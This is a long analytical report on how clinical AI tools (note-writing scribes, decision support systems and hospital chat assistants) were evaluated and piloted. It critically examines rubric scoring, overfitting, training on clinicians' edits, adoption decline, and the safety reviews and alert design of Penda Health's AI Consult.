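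The team accepted a rubric only if it reproduced the clinician's choice of best and worst note. The model scored both notes three times, and the best note's lowest score had to exceed the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, and the team used 1,646 of them, two for each case. Passing this test shows that the automated scorer can separate a very good note from a very bad one, but it is weaker evidence that the scorer can rank the notes in between.

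The clinicians spent 919 hours on this work over five months, including training. Shah and colleagues put the cost at about $29.50 per accepted rubric, assuming $100 an hour. But many accepted rubrics were left out of the final set. Counting only the 1,646 that were included, each rubric took about 34 minutes and cost $56, for a total of roughly $92,000. With the rubrics written, testing another version costs about $3,600 in computing.

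Clinicians found it especially hard to write criteria for treatment plans, including changes of medicine, follow-up visits and orders for scans. One said that rubrics for plans tended to be generic. They also struggled to write criteria for patients' emotions and for separating clinicians' remarks about themselves from the patient's history. Users had complained about thin treatment plans, so the test may have been least sensitive to one of the faults they most wanted Canvas to fix.

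### Seven versions and one large improvement

The team tested seven versions of Hyperscribe. Each wrote ten notes per case, five with models from OpenAI and five with models from Anthropic. In the table, the middle half of the scores lies between the lower and upper quartiles.

| Version | Main change | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 54.2% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
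| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 50.7% | 83.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 | More structured data | 50.0% | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| 4 | Detecting instructions section by section | 58.5% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
| 5 | Newer language models | 81.0% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| 6 | Cheaper models for simpler stages | 81.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 80.0% | 94.3% | 100.0% |

Three rounds of changes to the prompts and structure barely changed the median. Version 4 may have improved the weakest notes, since its lower quartile was higher than those of the first three versions. But the large improvement came when the team installed newer models, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the models contributed more to the gains than changes to prompts and data formats did. Their abstract still cites the rise from 84% to 95% as part of the evidence that their continuous process is effective.

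The process deserves some credit, because the reference set let the team confirm that the new models were better at this task before giving them to clinicians. The set also showed that version 6 could cut the cost of running the models by an estimated 20–30% without a measurable loss of quality. But scores might have risen about as much at a company that installed the same new models and ignored every complaint.

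The earlier work on prompts may still have mattered, because the new models might follow the revised prompts better than the old models did. To find out, the team would need to test both the old and revised prompts with both the old and new models. If the old prompts also scored about 95% with the new models, the improvement would come almost entirely from the models, but if they scored well below that, the revised prompts would have contributed too.

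At least a quarter of the newer versions' scores were also already perfect, so the test could show little further progress. The clinicians had written their rubrics after comparing notes from several versions, so the criteria probably focus on the faults in those notes. A newer model might make mistakes that no criterion covers.

Even the rankings from clinicians' rubrics agreed less when the notes were better. Shah and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The median tau between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three. Rubrics written by a language model, which cost $14 for the whole set, agreed with the clinicians' rubrics at 0.42 to 0.46 on those last three versions. This makes the model's rubrics useful for cheap, frequent checks, but it does not justify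 dropping the clinicians. On the earlier versions, where quality differed more, agreement was lower between the model's rubrics and the clinicians' than among the clinicians' own.

### Testing prompts with the model held fixed

Another scribe company, Tortus AI, found that prompt changes can have large effects even when the model stays the same. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who all worked at the company, describe 18 experiments there in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used one version of GPT-4 with fixed settings and aimed to change one thing at a time. Most experiments used the same 25 mock primary care consultations.

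The company built a platform called CREOLA for finding and classifying errors. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript, then checked the transcript for relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Across all the experiments, 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained unsupported claims, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The unsupported claims were more dangerous because 44% of them were major, compared with 17% of the omissions.

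In one series of experiments, better instructions about headings and writing style reduced major omissions from 61 to zero across the 25 notes. Another change, having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, made the notes much worse. Compared with an earlier prompt that had the model write the note directly, major unsupported claims rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Extracting facts first might seem a sensible way to improve accuracy, so without the test the team could easily have released this version.

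Reusing the same 25 consultations made the experiments easy to compare, but it also made the best results look better than they probably were. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, and chance moves each prompt's score independently with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the prompts' true quality, and the team will choose that prompt and report its score. Rewriting a prompt to correct errors in particular cases, as in the apixaban example, inflates the results further.

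This is called overfitting. A team can detect it by keeping a second set of cases that nobody consults while revising the system, and using them only to test the version chosen for release. If the team then changes the system in response to those results, it needs fresh cases.

Results on Canvas's larger set are less affected by chance, although its 736 real cases come from only 168 patients and so are not fully independent. Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the 11-point jump in version 5, which coincided with new models. Overfitting is a greater concern when a team has revised its prompts many times and claims an improvement of one or two points.

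### What a falling share of error reports can show

Clinicians' feedback also improved during live use. Error reports fell from 78.6% of their comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues see this as evidence that their fixes worked.

The paper gives two dates for the main release, November 2024 and November 2025. The later date is almost certainly right, because the team collected the comments between September and December 2025, and Sohail reported the public launch in March 2025. That leaves at most two months of comments after the release.

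The team reports 107 comments in total but does not give the number for each month. The percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September (11 error reports) and 20 in December (six error reports). Even with numbers this small, chance would rarely produce so large a shift if the comments were independent. But a few clinicians may have written many of them, which would weaken the evidence.

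The bigger problem is that nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how often clinicians used Hyperscribe. If the 11 error reports in September came from 1,000 visits and the six in December came from 500, the rate would have risen slightly, from 1.1% to 1.2%, even though error reports became a much smaller share of comments. The actual rate could have risen or fallen.

Unhappy clinicians may also have stopped using the tool, leaving satisfied colleagues to write most of the later comments. Shah and colleagues take the continued comments and increasing requests for new features as a sign that users were still engaged. But a smaller or different group could have written the same number of comments. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is small and may over-represent enthusiastic users. At Stanford, very few users gave feedback.

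Some complaints may have disappeared without any change to the software. The team answered at least seven comments with what it calls "customer education", explaining that Hyperscribe was working as designed. A clinician told this may stop reporting the behaviour as an error even though the notes are the same. If Canvas gave users the newer models during these months, those models could also account for part of the real improvement.

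More useful evidence would be the rate of serious errors in a random sample of notes from clinicians who used Hyperscribe in both September and December.

Four of the nine researchers worked for Canvas and developed Hyperscribe, the other five took part in the evaluation, and Canvas funded the study. The researchers had an interest in showing that their process worked, though they acknowledged that new models accounted for most of the rise in scores. Fierce Healthcare's *EMR company Canvas Medical launches Hyperscribe, an open source AI copilot* reports that Canvas made the code and evaluation framework public, so outsiders can at least examine the system.

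### Why clinicians' edits are hard to learn from

Besides changing prompts and software, a company can train a model on the edits clinicians make before signing a draft. Clinicians make these edits anyway, so a company can collect far more of them than ratings or comments.

But an edit does not show why the clinician made it. Suppose an AI scribe drafts a plan to continue the current treatment, and the clinician changes it to "potassium 5.9, stop spironolactone." The model may have missed this during the consultation, or the laboratory result may have arrived after the patient left, in which case no model could have written the sentence from the audio. Training a model to reproduce edits based on later results makes it more likely to invent plausible ones. Other edits reflect only a clinician's preference for bullet points or abbreviations.

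*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined edits to notes from 30,000 visits in which clinicians had used a commercial scribe. It estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input did not support. The estimate is rough because it relies on a language model, which flagged 57% of the notes, and on one researcher, who checked a sample of 20 and confirmed 80%. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half, before counting any notes the flagging model missed.

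The researchers then tested how learning from edits like these affects a model. Real edits are not public, so they built a substitute from the records of 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small models drafted summaries of patients' stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what clinicians had written. The researchers then fine-tuned each small model on the edited summaries, adjusting its weights to make similar text more likely.

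The trained models' summaries resembled the clinicians' more closely but contained more unsupported claims. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the team removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy.

Nurse practitioners found a similar pattern when they compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight cases, they judged the untrained models' summaries better supported by the records than those from models trained on all the edits. After the team filtered the edits, the trained models' summaries were at least as well supported as the untrained models' in nine cases. The test was small, and the simulated edits may differ from those of busy clinicians, but the results show why a company should not treat every signed note as a correct answer.

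### A hospital model that learned style before reasoning

In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem at a public hospital. They developed a model to draft inpatient notes over five months and three rounds of feedback. They fine-tuned it on the hospital's own notes and then used preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

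The model reliably learned the hospital's style and formatting, but it performed poorly on the parts of the note that required reasoning, such as the assessment and plan. It also struggled with complicated instructions, such as checking several kinds of earlier notes in a set order to find the patient's main complaint.

One likely reason is that a pair of notes does not show why one was preferred. If the preferred note is shorter, uses the hospital's abbreviations and recommends a safer medicine, the training rewards all three features. The abbreviations recur in thousands of notes, while the right medicine depends on the patient. A finished note also records the clinician's conclusion but often omits the reasoning behind it.

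The team therefore trained a model with rubrics based on what happened later in real admissions. One language model read the record of the whole admission and wrote a question about a decision partway through, along with criteria for a good answer. The model in training read only the earlier part of the record, answered the question and received a score. Unlike Canvas's rubrics, these rubrics could subtract points for unsafe advice.

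The resulting model scored 84.9% on the team's test, compared with 77.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. In a blinded comparison, however, doctors' preferences differed by specialty. Two orthopaedic surgeons chose its answers over GPT-5's in 85.6% of the comparisons where they had a preference, while two family doctors did so in 48.0% of theirs.

Length may explain part of the surgeons' preference. The new model's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-5's, and across all comparisons where the surgeons had a preference, they chose the longer answer 88.9% of the time. One surgeon saw thoroughness as protection against missing something, while the family doctors' group considered exhaustive lists of tests wasteful. A model trained on the surgeons' preferences could learn to write longer answers, whether or not the additional advice helps the patient.

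The model also made errors that its high score did not reflect. In its comments on the test cases, the family doctors' group recorded 37 instances of invented content. Most often, the model described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack when the patient was a woman in her seventies. After a positive pilot, the hospital extended the model across its network, where it has drafted thousands of notes a day for more than six months. Nagar and colleagues report how much clinicians use the model, but usage does not show how often clinicians catch an invented detail before saving the note.

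## Short pilots and what happened to use after the first weeks

A hospital may use a tool for years after a pilot of only a few weeks. By the end of a short pilot, clinicians may still be trying the tool out, or may already be giving up on it.

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in August, describes an early live evaluation of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models. The evaluation followed the DECIDE-AI guideline and took place in the emergency department of a tertiary hospital, which takes complicated cases from elsewhere. The journal's summary reports "safe integration but steadily declining clinical adoption over 4 weeks." Live evidence of this kind is still uncommon. Saleem and colleagues found that only eight of 20 studies of AI decision support in emergency departments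 were live or prospective.

The decline in adoption also weakens the finding on safety. A tool can appear safe because physicians ignore it. And if they use it less each week, most of the evidence about its safety comes from the first weeks, when they are probably most alert to its mistakes.

Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa runs an emergency department system called Shaked, which is almost certainly the same one. Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026) reported in July that the hospital had used it for six months. Its developers said it had cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes.

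Both these claims and the fall in adoption could be true. Besides its chat window, Shaked sends alerts to doctors' computers and recommends which patients should have scans first. Doctors could stop opening the chat while the recommendations still speed up scans. But the shorter waits would be weak evidence that Shaked helped if they came from a simple before–after comparison.

The developers also describe individual successes. In one case, a young woman's facial paralysis looked like a stroke until the system flagged her recent dental work, and a specialist found acute gum inflammation. Such cases show that an alert can help, but they don't show how many alerts lead physicians to look for problems that don't exist.

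*Human Beings Err More* (Shahaf, 2026), a Hebrew article published in partnership with Rambam, reports that the department was still using Shaked in October. Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed it, warned that constant help could weaken physicians' judgment. Shelly wants the system to leave them one step of the decision to complete themselves. A department with low adoption can still have this problem if some physicians rely heavily on the tool while others have abandoned it.

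### How an average hides a decline

Suppose 20 physicians pilot a tool for four weeks. The figures in this example are invented.

| Week | Eligible visits | Visits with the tool | Adoption | Physicians using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 60% | 20 |
| 2 | 500 | 220 | 44% | 15 |
| 3 | 500 | 160 | 32% | 11 |
| 4 | 500 | 120 | 24% | 8 |
| Whole pilot | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 20 |

Every physician used the tool, and adoption averaged 40% over the pilot but was only 24% in the last week. A hospital that planned for 40% would therefore see less use than it expected.

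Even the last week's adoption rate is a poor forecast, because the pilot ended too early to show whether the decline would continue. Use fell by about a quarter each week, and at that rate adoption would be about 7% by week eight. But the eight physicians still using the tool in week four may keep using it. Each used it in 15 visits that week, as many as the average physician in week one, so adoption might stay near 24%. A survey of current users would miss the 12 physicians who had stopped.

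### Novelty and extra support

Some early decline in use is normal. People often use a new tool more than their work requires because they are curious about what it can do. They may ask it questions they can already answer, or try every function once. This novelty effect fades as users find out which tasks the tool is good for. Use can also rise as people learn the tool, since some need several weeks to fit it into their routine.

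Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, found signs of a novelty effect during a two-month pilot of ChatGPT at the Mayo Clinic. They surveyed clinicians near the start and at the end. The median number of prompts per workday fell from 2.0 to 1.5, and the upper quartile fell from 6.3 to 2.0, which suggests that the heaviest users cut back most.

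The clinicians' reasons for using ChatGPT changed too. At first, 11 of 20 respondents mentioned clinical reasoning, but only 5 of 17 did at the end. By then, documentation and summarising had become the most common use. Souaid and colleagues suggest that clinicians tried many tasks and then kept to those where the tool was helpful, fast and less risky. This is plausible, but with so few responses, the difference could also be due to chance.

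The surveys were anonymous, so nobody could track individual clinicians from the first to the second. The response rate also fell, from 71% to 49%. At the end, 15 of the 17 respondents were using ChatGPT. If none of the 18 clinicians who didn't respond were using it, the true share of users would be 43% instead of 88%. The first survey went out after clinicians had had access for at least a week, so it could have missed a higher peak in the first days.

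Pilot users also get more help than later users will. With 30 users, developers can train each one, fix a login problem the same morning and call anyone who stops using the tool, but they can't do this for a thousand. A team can estimate how much this help matters by giving users only the hospital's planned post-release support for the last few weeks of the pilot.

### A Brussels hospital before and after release

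Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, recorded use of a chat assistant during a pilot and several months of wider use. The assistant runs inside the EHR and searches patients' records and medical literature. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel report that 28 senior physicians from nine specialties took part in the 30-day pilot. Eighteen used the assistant daily, and five stopped after first exploring it.

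Use stayed high even though the launch icon was missing for some patients in the first week and the tool sometimes failed to retrieve documents. The radiotherapy physicians worked out good prompts and shared them with each other. The researchers suspect some of this engagement came from the volunteers' curiosity and enthusiasm for technology. Other physicians might have given up when the icon was missing.

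"Daily" also seems to be a loose description. Active physicians averaged 2.32 conversations a day. At that rate, 18 physicians would have held about 880 conversations over about 21 working days, but the log contains 482 for the whole group. The average therefore probably covers only days when a physician used the tool. If so, the daily users opened it on about 12 days each, or roughly every other working day.

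The last week of a pilot is usually the best guide to later use, but at Saint-Luc the team switched on the complete system for that week. Until then, the assistant had searched only the hospital's own clinical documents. Physicians therefore had new functions to explore just as the novelty of the first version might have been wearing off.

The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it. About half of these users (532) used it at least once a week. The number of conversations per day surged while departments tested the system before its launch, and later rose gradually. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel conclude that the assistant had become a stable tool rather than a passing novelty.

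Five months of logs are much better evidence of lasting use than four weeks, but use was light. Even if the 532 weekly users had accounted for all the conversations, they would have averaged 28 each, or about five every 30 days. The pilot physicians, including those who stopped, averaged 17 in 30 days. The users' jobs may explain some of this difference, because the pilot included only senior physicians.

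A rising total can also hide a decline in each person's use. Suppose 100 people join every month, and each holds 20 conversations in their first month, ten in their second and five in every later month. The total rises from 2,000 in the first month to 4,500 in the fifth, even though each person uses the tool less after their first month. Once new people stop joining, the total will fall. A hospital can check for this by grouping users by the month they joined and tracking each group separately.

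The mix of tasks also changed. In the pilot, physicians used 25% of their conversations for differential diagnosis, or working out which conditions could explain a patient's symptoms. After release, clinical decision support made up 11%. The researchers consider the two mixes similar, and finding and summarising information was the main use in both periods. The categories and users differed slightly, but the change resembles the one at Mayo. If diagnostic questions become rarer after the first weeks, a pilot will overstate how often clinicians later use the tool for diagnosis.

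### Fewer ratings after release

At Saint-Luc, feedback fell much more clearly than use. Pilot physicians rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. After release, users left 190 ratings, fewer than one per 100 replies. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel attribute the drop to volunteers' enthusiasm and the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is studying them.

The drop in how often users rated answers is little evidence that the answers had improved or worsened. About half of the ratings were positive in both periods, 53% in the pilot and 47% afterwards. Users may have stopped rating answers once they no longer felt part of an experiment.

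Rare faults are harder to find when users rate few replies. A fault that affects one reply in 1,000 would appear in about 20 of the roughly 20,000 replies after release. If users rated those 20 as seldom as any others, the team would have only about a one-in-six chance of receiving even one rating of a faulty reply. The researchers therefore suggest checking random samples of conversations and using software to look for unsafe answers.

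### One week in radiology

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes an even shorter pilot, which ran for seven days at University Hospital Bonn in July 2025. Twenty-two radiologists received ten ready-made prompts for tasks such as correcting a report or writing its conclusion, and could use them whenever they wanted. The model, DeepSeek-R1, ran on the hospital's own server. The radiologists completed a survey at the end of the seven days.

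Activity peaked on the first day, when the system processed 40 requests in its busiest hour. Novelty may explain the peak, since 22 people trying each prompt once would generate 220 requests before anyone used the tool because they needed it. But work also varies over the week, and a one-week pilot covers each day only once, so it can't separate the two effects.

The pilot did show which tasks needed caution. Three of the 16 radiologists who used the tool to write conclusions reported at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm a patient if left uncorrected. Two of the 18 who used it to correct or improve reports also did. For both tasks, the radiologists had the findings in front of them and could compare the tool's output against them.

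The evidence for the reassuring results is weaker. Six tasks had no reported critical errors, but far fewer people tried some of them. Translation had the highest median quality rating, 9.5 out of 10, but only two users rated it. No independent panel checked the outputs, so errors were reported only if the radiologists noticed them. The pilot lasted a week, so the team had little chance to learn whether radiologists would check less carefully once they were used to the tool.

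The system is now a permanent service for more than 10,000 hospital employees. The works council, which represents staff, agreed to it on condition that use remained voluntary and that the hospital did not collect usage statistics to monitor employees. The data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days. These rules protect staff and patients, but they make it harder to find out who stopped using the tool and why. Weekly totals for whole departments might still show a decline without tracking individuals, if the works council accepted them.

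### A daily email after one month

Each morning, a tool in the Mayo Clinic's radiation oncology departments emails physicians a summary of every patient they will see that day, with a list of clinical trials that new patients might be able to join. Clinicians don't have to remember to open it. Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *The Daily Dose*, surveyed recipients one month after launch. Of the 55 respondents, 29 said they used the tool daily and 17 a few times a week.

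Holmes and colleagues describe the tool as widely adopted, but another 55 people who received the survey didn't answer it. The share of all recipients who regularly read the emails could be anywhere from 42%, if none of those 55 did, to 92%, if all of them did. The number of emails sent would not narrow this range, because the system sends them whether or not anyone reads them. To measure use of a tool like this, a hospital would need to record whether recipients open the emails or follow their links.

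After one month, about half of the respondents were satisfied with the tool's performance, while 31% were not. Some reported wrong summaries, missing critical information or unsuitable trials. A month may be too short to show whether people keep reading the tool's output after finding several such errors.

Respondents found the summaries especially helpful when covering for colleagues. The survey ran from August 1 to 27, when holidays may have made such cover more common than usual. A survey in November might have found less need for the tool even if its quality had not changed.

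The estimate of time saved depends heavily on the seven respondents who chose "more than 20 minutes". Holmes and colleagues used the midpoint of each answer range to calculate a total of about 560 minutes a day. Answers up to 20 minutes account for only about 240 of those minutes, so the other 320 must come from these seven people, at about 46 minutes each. If they each saved 25 minutes, the total would be about 415.

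### Declining need and declining trust

Use can fall because clinicians no longer need a tool or because they no longer trust it. A physician who has learned from repeated advice to order a certain test may not need the advice again. Another may stop using the tool after finding a diagnosis it invented. A simple usage count shows one fewer user in both cases, although the team has a fault to fix only in the second.

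More detailed logs can help distinguish the two:

| What to examine | Suggests less need | Suggests less trust |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which use falls | Mostly simple or familiar cases | Also the difficult cases the tool was meant for |
| A user's last sessions | Ordinary questions and accepted answers | Rejected answers, or the same question asked several ways |
| What the user does afterwards | The task becomes rarer, or the user does it well unaided | The user searches the chart by hand or turns to another tool |
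| Timing | A change in season, duties or types of patient | A serious error, followed by a drop among those who saw it |

For higher-stakes questions, some of the clinicians Souaid and colleagues surveyed preferred tools that link to evidence. They still needed answers, but they wanted a source they could check. If the hospital had looked only at its ChatGPT log, it might have concluded that they had fewer clinical questions.

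The team should first rule out practical obstacles. At Saint-Luc, a physician who couldn't see the launch icon might have seemed to have lost interest. Logs of failed requests and slow replies can reveal some of these problems, but not a missing icon, because no request is sent.

The team also needs to count visits in which the tool could have helped, as well as visits in which someone used it. If an emergency department sees half as many patients with complicated histories in week four as in week one, use of a chart-summary tool could halve even if physicians trust it as much as before. If use falls but the number of such patients doesn't, the team has more reason to look for errors, delays or a better alternative.

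Even a good log leaves some cases unclear, because clinicians may stop using the software without rejecting an answer or changing anything else it records. The simplest remedy is to ask them why they stopped. Only five people stopped in the Saint-Luc pilot, few enough for someone to call each one.

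## AI Consult in Nairobi, redesigned after its first pilot

Clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, used its decision support tool, AI Consult, far more in September 2024 than in February. But they still left it closed in many visits where it could have helped, so Penda rebuilt it so that clinicians no longer had to open it.

The clinics are open day and night and record more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. Clinical officers treat everything from infant diarrhoea to high blood pressure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that put decision trees for common conditions into the EHR. Within a year, while other quality work was also under way, adherence to guidelines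 rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But decision trees help only with the conditions they are written for, and Penda hoped that a language model could comment on the rest.

### The first version and two safety reviews

From February 2024, clinicians could click a button in the EHR and choose one of several prompts. The software then sent the visit's data, without the patient's identity, to a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and displayed the reply. Early users found the replies too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a prompt that returned a single paragraph. This prompt soon became the most popular, with 61% of uses over eight months, compared with 15% for the original comprehensive prompt.

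Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the early rollout and scored each reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 replies a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge the remaining case because the notes had too little detail. The team found no harmful advice, which encouraged Penda to develop the tool further. With 99 cases, however, the true rate of harmful advice could have been as high as about 3%.

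A larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found more problems. A panel of Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). They considered 37 of these (2.5% of all encounters) major concerns. The most common errors were recommending an unsuitable medicine and leaving out an important possible diagnosis. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

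Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two reviews. If 7.8% of replies had been harmful by the audit team's standards, a sample of 99 would have contained no harmful replies only about once in 3,000 tries. The physicians probably applied a stricter standard than Penda's own staff. The two reviews may not disagree much about serious errors, because if only the 2.5% of replies with major concerns counted as harmful, a sample of 99 would contain none about 8% of the time. Ratings of major concerns also depended on judgment, since one physician accounted for 10 of the 37.

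The larger study also covered only the comprehensive prompt. Its 7.8% figure may not apply to the short summaries that most clinicians were reading, which had less room for both bad advice and warnings.

In 62% of encounters, clinicians did not change their notes in response to the advice. They removed or reduced a risk in their own first notes in 118 of 547 cases (22%), but at least partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful than on helpful guidance.

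Inertia may explain part of this difference. The researchers re-examined the major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by leaving the plan alone, but had to change the plan to follow good advice.

Penda would not have learned any of this from users' ratings. Clinicians rated 31% of the replies, a far larger share than ChatEHR's users did, and 99.5% of their ratings were positive.

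### How often clinicians used it, and why they didn't

Published adoption figures for the first version range from 22% to about 60%. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs for the first eight months in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, gave a rougher figure to Park (2025), in *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*.

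| Source | Period | Share of visits with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Obong'o and colleagues | February to September 2024 | 21.7% |
| Obong'o and colleagues | End of that period | 47% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | July to September 2024 | 46.8% |
| Park, reporting Korom's estimate | First version, no dates | About half |
| Korom and colleagues | First version, no dates | About 60% |

The lowest figure includes the first five months, February to June, when clinicians used the tool in only about one visit in nine. They used it in about 56,000 visits over the full eight months. About 37,000 of those were in the last three months, which leaves about 19,000 for the first five.

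The two 47% figures match by coincidence, because one is the rate of use at the end of a period of growth and the other is an average over three months of that period. The studies also seem to have counted different things. Obong'o and colleagues counted about 32,000 visits a month, including dental and laboratory visits, in which clinicians rarely used the tool, while Agweyu and colleagues counted about 26,000 consultations. By September, seven of the 16 clinics were using the tool in more than 60% of consultations, so Penda's own figure probably covers the last part of the pilot.

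Clinics varied widely around these averages. In September, clinicians used the tool in 81% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic but in 41% at Umoja 2. If a hospital chain had piloted the tool at only one of these clinics, its view of the tool's appeal would have depended heavily on which one it chose.

In interviews, staff described early fears that the software would replace them, which training and support from colleagues helped ease. Some used it for most tasks, while others opened it only for complicated cases or to confirm a decision. Nine staff said it could lengthen a visit, but 13 said it saved them from walking between rooms to ask a colleague.

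Several complaints were about the tool's local knowledge. It sometimes recommended medicines that were unavailable in Kenya, and four people had seen it misidentify medicines, for example by mistaking Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic. The physicians in the safety study judged that 99% of replies followed local guidelines, but clinicians may remember the few that did not. Unreliable internet connections also delayed replies.

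Korom told Park that clinicians often had no time to read the text or felt they didn't need it. When a tool runs only on request, clinicians will use it if they are unsure, but they have no reason to if they are confident and wrong. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommend looking for alternatives to tools that clinicians must actively consult.

### Automatic checks in three colours

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that checks every visit in the background. Each time a clinician fills in an important field and moves to another, the software sends the current record to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software uses separate prompts for five stages of the visit: vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, and treatment. Each prompt defines the severity levels and gives worked examples, and some include Kenyan guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and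 a suggested action.

Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

One clinician saw a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and the antibiotic metronidazole. The laboratory had found no parasites in the child's stool. The treatment check returned red because nothing in the record justified the antibiotic, and the clinician removed it. The first version would have flagged the antibiotic only if the clinician had doubted the prescription enough to ask.

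Automatic checks increase the risk of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many needless warnings start to dismiss every warning. The software ran roughly seven or eight checks per visit. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a needless red alert, almost a third of visits would have at least one.

Penda adjusted the alert thresholds by rewriting the prompts. It added examples to make missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history also triggered too many red alerts. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting all of them would have changed clinicians' practice too much, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. For example, it instructed the model not to give a red alert because the notes on a mild sore throat lack a sexual history. As a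 result, clinicians may not ask some useful questions.

### Problems that appeared only in live use

Penda's clinical and IT staff tested the new version extensively before release and kept revising it during the first month of live use. They collected feedback through surveys and online discussions and watched clinicians work at every clinic.

| Problem | Found in | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Advice came when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, after the clinician had explained the plan | Testing | Run the check when the clinician leaves a field |
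| Acknowledging one red alert set off another check, and sometimes another alert | Testing | Stop acknowledgments from starting checks |
| Moderate concerns could not appear without interrupting the clinician | Testing | Add the yellow bell |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way | Testing | Add the green tick |
| Replies slowed down when many clinicians used the system at once | Live use | Rewrite the code, bringing the average below three seconds |
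| Alerts asked for tests that the clinics could not do, or for children's blood pressure | Live use | Revise the prompts |
| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines | Live use | Coach them to write during the visit |

The delays depended on how many people were using the system at once, so a small test team was unlikely to notice them. They mattered because advice that arrives after the clinician has spoken to the patient is awkward to follow. Penda had already chosen GPT-4o over slower reasoning models for this reason, although those models can do better on difficult medical questions.

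Staff trying out the software with test cases would have had no reason to reproduce the habit of writing notes late. The unwanted blood pressure alerts, though, could probably have been found without a live pilot. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) explains that Penda does not routinely measure children's blood pressure. Running the checks on records of a few hundred past visits by children would very likely have produced the same alerts without interrupting anyone. The current prompt states that blood pressure is not expected in children under 12, and another now states that Zefcolin is a cough syrup.

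Live use also exposed a more dangerous fault in which red alerts did not always appear on clinicians' screens early in the first month. During that time, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit. The model had produced several red alerts during the visit, recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so it could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

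Clinicians' ratings of the new version improved with the repairs. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, and between 4% and 7% in each later week. Clinicians still had complaints at the end. One reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

### Shadow mode and the left-in-red rate

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. OpenAI paid for the accompanying study, took part in the analysis and advised on the tool's further development.

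For the other half, the software made the same checks in shadow mode. Hospitals usually run shadow mode before a launch, but Penda ran it alongside the launch, which gave it a comparison group for the alerts.

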